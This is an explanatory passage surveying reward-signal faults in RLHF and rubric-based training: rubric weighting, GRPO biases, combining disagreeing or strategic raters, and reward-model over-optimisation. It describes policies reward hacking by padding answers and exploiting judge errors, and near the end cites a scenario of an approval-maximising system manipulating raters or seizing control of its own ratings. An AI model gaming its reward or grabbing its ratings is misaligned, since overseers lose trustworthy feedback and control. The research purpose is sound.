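Suppose a rubric for the ibuprofen question has ten equally weighted criteria. Nine are each met if the answer mentions a particular useful thing, and the tenth is met if everything in the answer is true. A long answer that mentions all nine things but gives a dangerous dose scores 0.9, while a short, accurate answer that mentions six of them scores 0.7.

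In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested separately for bad judging and bad rubrics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

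Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Both judges used the same rubrics, so the difference came from the judges.

The judges' most common mistake was to give credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. Splitting such criteria might help the same judge avoid the mistake, but the study did not test this. If splitting did help, the mistake would be due partly to the judge and partly to how the criteria were written.

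To examine the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the original medical model with the one trained by the strong judge. With the rubric in front of them, the panel's models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also scored particular qualities on a seven-point scale:

| Quality | Change after training |
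|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required checking facts or confirming that something undesirable was absent. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way an answer could mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of the second group fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became longer and contained more false claims.

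Using the strong judge more than halved the loss of overall quality in both subjects. Most of the remaining loss is probably a signal fault, since even a better judge can't penalise an error that the rubric doesn't mention. The evidence is not conclusive, because Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once and did not test a rubric with more negative criteria. They also used language models as the final judges, and these may share preferences, such as for brevity.

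In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) add known biases to a judge. They can then observe when a policy begins to exploit each bias, so their method is suited to studying the rater's contribution to reward hacking.

Developers have tried two kinds of remedy. Rubric Dropout randomly omits some criteria at each training step, so the policy never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that such methods don't fix the rubric's defects, and proposes repairing the rubric before training. This seems to address Mahmoud and colleagues' result more directly, because omitting criteria cannot add a missing one.

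### Scaling scores within a group

After combining the scores, many developers rescale them with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models. For each question, the policy writes a group of answers. The advantage that training uses for each answer is

advantage = (answer's score − group mean) / group standard deviation

This puts easy and hard questions on a common scale but discards information about how far apart the scores are. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two answers, each scored 0 or 1 on two qualities. In one group, the first answer fails on both qualities and the second succeeds on one, so their totals are 0 and 1. In another group, the first answer fails on both and the second succeeds on both, so their totals are 0 and 2.

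| Totals | Mean | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages | Advantages if each quality is scaled separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 1.41 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

GRPO produces the same update in both cases, although the second answer in the second group is twice as far ahead. Liu, Dong and colleagues propose an alternative, GDPO, which scales the scores for each quality within the group before adding them, then rescales the results across the whole training batch. *BalCapRL* (2026) includes a more general proof that adding the scores first discards information about trade-offs, because different combinations with the same total become indistinguishable.

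The loss affects training in practice. Liu, Dong and colleagues taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Over five runs, GRPO averaged 30.2% accuracy and 76.3% correctly formatted replies, while GDPO averaged 32.8% and 80.7%. The gains are modest, but rater error can't explain them, because programs calculated both rewards by comparing the output with known answers and format rules.

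Scaling each quality's scores separately can introduce a different distortion. If two answers differ by 0.01 in style and by 1 in safety, dividing each quality's scores by their standard deviation makes the two differences count equally. Any priority for safety over style must then come from the developer's weights.

Under GRPO, the weights may have less influence than they appear to. *Decomposer* (2026) notes that a quality whose scores vary widely can dominate the total whatever weights the developer intended. Changing a weight can also have little effect when one quality is much easier to achieve than another. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, and keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers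 on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points.

A condition worked better than a lower weight. The researchers gave the reward for length only when the answer was also right, so the model could no longer earn anything with a short wrong answer. The results on AIME were:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
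| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length reward only for right answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only for right answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the separate reward, both methods shortened nearly every answer but produced fewer correct ones. With the condition, GDPO produced more correct answers than the original model and still kept most of them short. The checks of length and correctness were the same throughout, so the loss of accuracy came from how the signal combined them, and a different combination could fix it.

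### Length and difficulty bias

GRPO can distort training even with a single reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces two biases to divisions in GRPO's formula. The first spreads an answer's advantage evenly over its tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token receives −0.01 in an answer of 100 tokens but only −0.001 in one of 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Right answers get more encouragement per token when they are short.

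DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, wrote longer and longer answers as training progressed, which many researchers took as a sign of more advanced reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that the length bias may explain part of the growth. They compared ordinary GRPO with a version that removes both divisions, called Dr. GRPO, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Answers kept getting longer with ordinary GRPO even after improvement had slowed, while Dr. GRPO led to much shorter wrong answers and about the same accuracy. The team also found the division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it.

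*RL in Name Only* (2025) traces the length bias to the same cause. In its experiments, a related method produced longer outputs when trained on both right and wrong answers than when trained on right answers alone, as expected if the weaker penalty on long mistakes causes the bias.

The second bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the answers in a group are right or nearly all are wrong. Suppose the policy solves one question half the time and another one time in eight. The division reduces the first question's influence on training from about 2.3 times the second's to about 1.5 times. Using a fixed Llama model's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) estimates that the division raises the share of the training signal coming from extremely easy or hard problems from 13.9%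 to 24.7%.

Both biases would remain even if every answer were marked correctly. The length bias is therefore clearly a fault in the signal, but the difficulty bias is a fault only if the developer didn't intend it, since a developer might reasonably want to emphasise problems that the policy rarely solves. Removing the division by the standard deviation is not always safe. When Liu, Dong and colleagues removed it in their tool-use experiment, the model learned to make correct calls about as well as before, but none of its replies had the required format.

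## Combining the ratings of people who disagree

Developers also have to combine ratings from people who want different things. Suppose 55% of users gain 1 from answer A and the other 45% lose 10, while answer B leaves everyone at 0. Each user correctly reports which answer they prefer. A wins 55% of the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model scores it about 0.20 above B, and a policy trained to maximise the score always gives A. Users then lose an average of 3.95 (4.5 − 0.55).

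Nobody misjudged anything, so by the standard of average welfare, the fault is in how the signal is built. That standard assumes one person's loss can outweigh another's gain. Some of the remedies below replace average welfare with a different goal.

### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input. Hidden context can be the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed or the day of the week. They prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model combines judgements from different contexts by Borda count, which ignores how strong each rater's preferences are.

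In one example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income customers slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the assistant mention the grant less, and poorer students lose advice they badly need.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Standard fitting does recover it if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The danger is greatest when people disagree mainly about particular answers, as with the grant.

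They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half the pairs of replies for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They fitted reward models to each half and to the whole. The combined model's training data did not include which question the raters had answered. They then tested the models on pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One reply in each pair was safe.

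| Reward model | Ratings used | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number, and a wide range suggests disagreement. The cautious version uses a low score from that range, the 1st percentile. This nearly halved the standard combined model's preference for harmful replies but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. Predicting a range without using the low score did not help.

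The experiment tested the reward models' choices but did not use the models to train a chatbot. The developer could also have fitted two separate models, because the dataset recorded which question each rater answered. Distributional scores are more useful when no such record exists. Their drawback is that a small group's objection can get an answer rejected, which may be right for dangerous advice but not for a useful answer that a few people dislike.

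### How much welfare a rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss with a ratio:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility that the method delivers

A method's distortion measures how far users fall short of the utility they could have had, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means they get all of it, and a distortion of 2 means they get half. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person's choices between two options follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap between the options' utilities multiplied by a number β.

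Here β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer (unrelated to the β in the KL penalty). As with a single rater, some inconsistency is useful because it shows how much people care. If β is 1 on the scale used in the opening example, users who gain from A choose it 73% of the time and users who lose from it almost never do. A then wins only 40% of comparisons, and training correctly favours B. If β is 10, people hardly ever err, and A again wins 55% of comparisons.

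How inconsistently users choose between two answers is an imperfect measure of how strongly they prefer one, because the probability of choosing it can't rise above 1 however strong the preference is. Suppose β is 5. About 2.5% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. Every answer then wins half its comparisons. The special answer is worth about 2.5 times as much on average as any other, but the data don't distinguish it from them.

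Repeated comparisons by one person would reveal the strength of the preference, but one comparison from each of many people does not, since the developer sees only the mixture. Gölz and colleagues prove these approximate bounds for large β:

| Method | No limit on how far training moves the policy | KL limit on how far training moves it |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO | Between β and β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β |
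| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |

A KL limit can hurt RLHF. Suppose β is 10 and there are three possible answers, a, b and c. One user in 5,000 wants only b. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Nearly every comparison sets a or b against c. Both almost always lose, but b wins slightly more often because the few users who want it almost always pick it, so b gets a higher reward than a. If the starting model almost never gives c, the KL limit keeps the trained model from giving it often. Training then favors b over a, although a is worth about 500 times as much to the average user.

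This construction works only if raters compare answers very unlike those the starting model usually gives. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how large RLHF's distortion can get when the pairs come from the starting model itself, which is closer to ordinary practice. For some other ways of choosing pairs, the distortion has no upper limit.

### Preferences that everyone shares

A weaker requirement for a combining rule is that when everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Voting theorists call this Pareto optimality. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that standard reward fitting can violate it when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features.

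Their counterexample uses two features, here called detail and warmth. Suppose 60% of raters value both equally, while 40% care only about having less detail. Three answers have detail and warmth of (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the two groups rank them in opposite orders. The best-fitting weights are about 0.27 for detail and 0 for warmth.

Suppose each answer also has a near-copy, and the copy of the third is (−0.01, 0.02). Everyone prefers this copy to the original, the first group because it is better for them by 0.01 and the second because it has less detail. But the fitted weights hardly change, and they still give the copy a lower score than the original.

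Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why a tiny difference that everyone agrees on has little influence on the fitted weights. When people disagree, a large gap in scores fits one side's choices badly, so fitting keeps the weights small. Comparisons between very different answers then largely determine those weights.

Ge and colleagues show that the same method also fails pairwise majority consistency. This axiom requires the reward model to reproduce any ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, provided the model can express it. They designed a voting rule that satisfies both axioms, but it needs complete rankings of a fixed set of answers, which developers rarely have. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that accepts partial preferences and violates the axioms less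 often than Bradley–Terry fitting, but making it efficient for large numbers of answers remains an open problem.

Pareto optimality can still fail with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width. They also show that changing the data can help. For weighted sums, they recover Pareto optimality in an idealised case where the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and the differences are equally large, although majority consistency can still fail in that case.

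The unanimous preference in the example concerns two nearly identical answers, so reversing it does little harm. The theorems don't show how often larger reversals occur. Unanimity is also rare when there are many raters. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the axiom more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which often agree.

### Welfare floors, Nash learning and separate policies

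One way to protect a minority is to maximise the welfare of the worst-off group. In the opening example this rule chooses B. But it would also choose B if 99% of users gained 10 from A and 1% lost 1, even though that would give up an average gain of 9.89 per user.

A welfare floor is less drastic. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, maximise average welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a chosen level. They prove that this amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it.

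The researchers applied the method to preferences estimated from 2,387 people who had compared chatbot replies. Some of these people would do worse under pooled RLHF than if the model chose between replies at random, and the same was true when the researchers maximised average welfare directly. A welfare floor limited these losses but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of the drop was due to a few people whose interests conflicted with everyone else's. To use a floor, a developer has to know who gave each rating and put everyone's welfare on a common scale.

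Nash learning changes the combining rule and doesn't require identifying the raters. It searches for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in comparisons averaged over the population, rather than fitting scores. The result can be a random mixture of answers. Its bound of β/2 holds whichever pairs the raters compared, so it avoids the problem with answers a, b and c. But it would still choose A in the opening example, because A beats B by 55% to 45%. No method can detect from reliable comparisons alone that the minority has more at stake.

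If the assistant can recognise the two groups, it can give A to one and B to the other. The average gain is then 0.55, better than any single answer achieves. But real users belong to many overlapping groups, and 20 yes-or-no characteristics produce more than a million combinations. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a single policy for all the combinations. It takes a user's groups into account and achieves the optimal distortion bound for every group at once. The number of comparisons the method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but small groups still require a lot of data.

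Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Choosing a coffee is much simpler than answering open-ended questions, and the method gains little if knowing someone's group doesn't help predict what they want. Separate answers are also impossible when one decision affects everyone, such as who should receive a donated kidney.

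### Raters who exaggerate

All the results so far assume honest raters, but a rater who understands the combining rule may do better by lying. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that can be applied to the health assistant. Rater 1 cares only about brevity, and Rater 2 only about warnings. A balanced answer scores 0.5 on both, while a terse one scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warnings. Training estimates each rater's preferences and chooses the answer with the higher total score.

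| What Rater 1 claims | Total for the balanced answer | Total for the terse answer | Rater 1's real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| To value brevity only (the truth) | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 | 0.5 |
| To value brevity and dislike warnings | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 | 0.75 |

Rater 1 gets the terse answer by pretending to dislike warnings. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one such rater can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad. Maximising the worst-off person's welfare doesn't prevent such pretence, because people can then gain by pretending to be worse off.

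A method is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting. The researchers prove that, with k raters, no strategy-proof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare. Their proof uses a classic result from voting theory that a strategy-proof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Either kind of rule can serve most people badly.

They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategy-proof. It estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature and takes the median instead of the mean. If three raters report weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the third changes theirs to 10, the mean rises from 0.3 to 3.5 while the median stays at 0.3. With enough ratings from each person, a rater gains almost nothing by lying, provided the policy can adjust every feature independently.

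But taking the median also discards strong preferences that are sincere. In the opening example, the median user gains 1 from A, so this rule would choose A. The researchers' proof that the method approaches the best average welfare relies on the median being close to the mean in a large group, which isn't true in the example. A rule that gave more weight to the people who lose 10 would give others a reason to claim that they lose 10 too.

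Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about ordinary RLHF when the policy gives each answer about as often as raters choose it. On average, this has the same effect as picking a rater at random for each question and following their choice. If raters choose without error, nobody gains by lying, because exaggeration can't make a vote count for more. In the opening example, this policy gives A 55% of the time, and the average user loses 2.17. The incentive to lie can return when training pushes the policy towards giving the highest-scoring answer every time, since Borda count is well known for rewarding misreports.

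*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats collecting feedback as an unsolved incentive problem, and suggests modelling differences between raters and asking for richer labels. All of these results concern what raters could gain by lying, not how often they lie. A paid annotator who never uses the product has less reason to lie than an organised group of users.

### Fewer raters on a finer scale

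Estimating how opinion is distributed costs money, whichever rule a developer chooses. The usual method is regularised averaging, which takes the share of raters who gave each score and pulls it towards a typical distribution. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network could learn to combine the scores better.

The researchers had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics at family gatherings, on a scale from −5 to 5. The network received the scores of up to 20 crowdworkers and learned to predict the distribution of the other 19 people's scores. The researchers also converted the scores to coarser scales and measured how many raters the network needed to match regularised averaging.

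| Scale | Fewer raters needed, predicting the distribution | Fewer raters needed, using losses typical of RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Five points | 44% | 29% |
| Eleven points | 54% | 36% |

On a two-point scale, the network still needed about 17 raters to match averaging with 18. The researchers attribute this to the information that averaging discards. To estimate how many people would give at most a certain score, averaging uses only whether each rater was above or below that score, which is all a two-point rating shows. The network can also learn that a particular person is harsh, so a mild score from them suggests others will be enthusiastic. It can learn this because its input shows which rater gave each score, information that pooled RLHF treats as hidden context.

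Training the network also requires scores, which reduces the saving. In the researchers' example, averaging 20 scores on each of 10,000 questions takes 200,000 scores. Using the network takes 14 per question, plus 20 more on each of 1,000 training questions, for a total of 160,000, or 20% fewer. Kagrecha and colleagues did not train a reward model on the results, and every rater in their study answered every question, which is rare in large projects. A better estimate of disagreement also doesn't determine how to handle it.

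### What the raters are there to do

How a developer should combine conflicting ratings depends on why it asked the raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes three roles for raters and what each implies for handling disagreement.

| Role of the raters | Example | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stand in for the designer | Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | As noise around the designer's view, which a majority vote can reduce |
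| Supply evidence about a fact | Is this dose correct? | As error, which a majority of competent raters can reduce |
| Supply evidence about a community's standards | Is this word offensive? | As part of the answer, so keep the percentages |
| Hold authority as representatives | Should the assistant take a side in a political controversy? | As a conflict to settle by a fair procedure |

Majority voting works well for facts if raters are usually right and make independent mistakes. Five raters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 84% of the time. That reasoning doesn't apply to the opening example, where the 45% are not mistaken about anything. If those raters represent the public, the developer needs a reason for overriding them that they could regard as fair. A welfare floor may provide one, and so may a majority vote, especially if the people it overrules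 might win on other questions.

Problems arise when a developer collects ratings for one purpose and combines them for another. OpenAI's InstructGPT team said it was training the model on its own preferences, and it tended to reject applicants for rating work who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. This filter makes sense when raters stand in for the researchers, but it would defeat the purpose of a panel meant to represent the public, because it removes dissenters before the ratings are combined.

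Even filtering annotators for quality can have this effect. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators from their data, average ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing unreliable raters may improve the ratings as evidence, but it takes away those raters' vote if they have authority over the outcome.

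## Fitting a reward model and optimising against it

Even if all raters agree and make no mistakes, the reward model has to estimate the scores of answers that nobody rated.

Suppose raters compare answers about ibuprofen that are all between half a page and a page long. The longer ones mention more drug interactions, so the raters correctly prefer them. A reward model could fit these comparisons by scoring answers on length or on the number of interactions they mention. Both rules rank every rated pair the same way, but only the length rule would give a high score to a ten-page answer full of padding, and nothing in the ratings shows which rule is right. If the reward model has learned to score length, training will push the policy towards padding.

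*Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* points out that this can happen even when a perfect reward signal exists, if the signal takes too many resources to use at every training step. The policy can then exploit the reward model's errors on cases outside the sample of perfect ratings, which is a signal fault.

### An ideal annotator and a flawed reward model

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) gives a very small example of this problem, with eight prompts, eight possible responses and one right response to each prompt. For every prompt, an ideal annotator prefers the right response to two randomly chosen wrong ones. The other five wrong responses never appear in the data for that prompt, so 40 of the 64 combinations of prompt and response have no rating.

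The fitted reward model differed substantially from the ideal one, and so did the policy trained on it. Yan and colleagues blame the missing combinations and random disturbances in training. They then fitted three more reward models to the same kind of data with different random seeds, and trained the policy to maximise

λ × (expected reward from the main model) + (1 − λ) × (lowest expected reward from any of the others)

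The policy learned the best behaviour with λ = 0.4, probably because the models give similar scores to responses in the data and different scores to other responses. Suppose the main model scores a wrong, unrated response 1.2 and the right one 1.0, while the lowest scores from the other models are −0.5 for the wrong response and 0.9 for the right one. Weighting the main score by 0.4 and the lowest score by 0.6 gives the wrong response 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 and the right one 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94.

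The researchers also tried the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using five reward estimates from one shared network. After 800 training steps, average benchmark accuracy was 2.42% higher with λ = 0.4 than with the main estimate alone. In another comparison, training on the lowest of the five estimates beat training on the highest in 12 of 16 benchmarks. Yan and colleagues suggest that overrating is more harmful than underrating because most prompts have several good answers. A policy that misses an underrated good answer can still find another, but if a bad answer is overrated, training pushes the policy towards it.

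This remedy works only if the reward models make different mistakes. If they have all learned to give longer answers higher scores, even the lowest estimate will favour padding.

### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold model

The more a policy trains, the further it can move from the answers that people rated. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect on models from the GPT-3 family. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human raters. It scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled as preferred. The researchers fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to most of these comparisons and kept a tenth for testing.

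They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked the gold score. They used two methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With a and b as constants that depend on the reward model, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

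reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

In both cases, the gold score first rises and then falls, while the small model's own score keeps rising. The table applies the best-of-n formula with the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25. The number of answers, n, needed to reach each distance comes from the KL divergence for best-of-n, which is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| Distance d | KL divergence | Answers to choose from | Gold score |
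|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | About 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | About 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | About 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | About 24 million | 0 |

The peak is at d = a/(2b), which is 2 here. Choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from six, and choosing from 24 million is no better than taking the first answer. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), which is about 2.72 when a = 1 and b = 0.5. The gold score there is about 1.36.

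Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the results well.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

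A KL penalty, the standard protection against over-optimisation, did not improve the gold score at any distance from the initial policy. It only made the policy stop moving away from that starting point earlier, which a developer could achieve by ending training sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

### Why the true score falls

Random error in the reward model can't easily explain the fall in the true score. Suppose the model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. When the policy finds answers that score 2 points above average, 1 of those points is real, on average, and the other is noise. The true score still rises, but only half as much as the reward model's score.

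The true score can fall only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy's outputs become less like the training data. Gao and colleagues think this is mainly what happened, and give answer length as an example. Longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond a certain length.

The gold model labelled every pair correctly by its own standard, so the fall comes from a fault in the signal. The experiment leaves out the errors people make when they rate answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments with and without such errors, again using a reward model as the source of truth. Reward hacking appeared even with clean labels and became worse with noisy labels or less data. In some cases the true score fell from the start. A gentler version of best-of-n kept the true score near its peak when the researchers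 tuned it well.

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that omit the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in DPO and similar methods. Win rates judged by GPT-4 followed Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, although another simple curve fitted about as well. Correcting for answer length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

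Developers can't yet work out from these results how many ratings they need. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons without finding an explicit law for its effect. It also cites evidence that scoring cautiously and combining several reward models can reduce the damage.

Optimisation does not cause this harm when the reward is exact. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model learned to explain decisions by citing the features behind them. Training on an exact reward raised its true score on unseen cases from 0.73 to 0.87, averaged over two runs. When the model was trained on a flawed reward that checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, it learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three mattered.

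### Ratings that go out of date

Collecting new ratings during training lets raters correct the reward model where the policy now exploits it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested training without this correction by collecting all the ratings at the start. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

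The early ratings could have had this effect even if they were correct. A beginner's games show many lost points and few well-played winning shots, so a reward model trained on them learns more about defence than attack. Once the agent stopped losing points, it needed ratings of behaviour that had not existed when the raters worked.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a follow-up by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, describes a similar test in which the researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent. In three games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), this agent did much worse than one whose reward model kept learning alongside it. A reward model that has learned from a whole training run can therefore still train a new agent badly.

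Even when the reward model was updated during training, the agent's performance sometimes dropped while its predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy, but these drops were temporary. Noisy labels made this problem worse and continued training of the reward model limited it, so it depends on both the labels and how the reward model is trained.

Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of what refreshing is worth. If a developer covers the same total distance in k equal rounds and fits a new reward model for each, the gold score rises by

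b · d · ln k

In the earlier example, with b = 0.5 and d = 2.72, four rounds would add about 1.88 to the peak score of 1.36. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances can be summed. It can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

### Does maximising approval search for the rater's mistakes?

New ratings correct the reward model's errors but not the rater's. Paul Christiano, who proposed the approval-directed agent Arthur, worried that a system that maximises approval would look for the rater's errors. The action with the highest rating might be one that the rater misunderstands and expects to have impossibly good consequences. The most persuasive argument might exploit a human weakness. In an extreme case, viewing a proposal could compromise the rater's computer and give the system control of its own ratings.

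Christiano still thinks this objection is probably not fatal. In the system he imagines, a person reviews a small share of the proposed actions before the system takes them. He knows of no credible, concrete scenario in which the maximising itself would be especially harmful, and he thinks the available safety measures are plausibly sufficient. But he would feel more comfortable with a system that didn't use its ingenuity to exploit its users.

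This reply is a judgement about what is likely, not a proof. Gao and colleagues treated the gold model's scores as the truth and measured only how the smaller models departed from them, so their results neither confirm nor refute the reply. Their results do show that optimisation can find errors without any intention to deceive, because the policies only had to become more likely to write whatever scored well.

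### Accurate rankings that teach slowly

Developers often judge a reward model by how often it ranks two answers correctly. Razin and colleagues prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that the scores must also vary among the answers the policy currently writes. If they hardly vary, both the reward model's score and the true reward rise slowly, even when the ranking is accurate.

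Suppose a policy gives each of three answers a third of the time, and two reward models score them:

| Answer | True worth | Scores from model A | Scores from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | 1 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Correct but vague | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Off topic | 0 | 0.50 | 0.1 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly, and model B gets one wrong. In a simple policy-gradient method, the push towards an answer is its probability multiplied by the difference between its score and the average score. For the best answer, the push is about 0.003 with model A and 0.21 with model B. At this point, the policy therefore learns the best answer about 63 times as fast with the less accurate model.

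Multiplying model A's scores by 50 would fix this example, but it would not help if the reward model separated only answers that the policy never writes. If a reward model gives all polite answers 0.9 and all rude ones 0, its scores vary widely overall, but a policy that is always polite gets 0.9 every time and learns nothing. Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward model can differ from one starting policy to another, so an accuracy benchmark that ignores the policy can't identify the best one.

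Dividing scores by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, enlarges small differences along with any errors in them. If all the scores are identical, there is no difference to enlarge. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a reward for the outcome alone provided no learning signal in 137 of 150 training steps, and the true score drifted down to 0.71, slightly below where it began.

If the ratings are accurate but the policy learns slowly, the fault is in the signal. Slow learning is less dangerous than learning the wrong behaviour, but if a developer responds by training for longer, the policy has more opportunity to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

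### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

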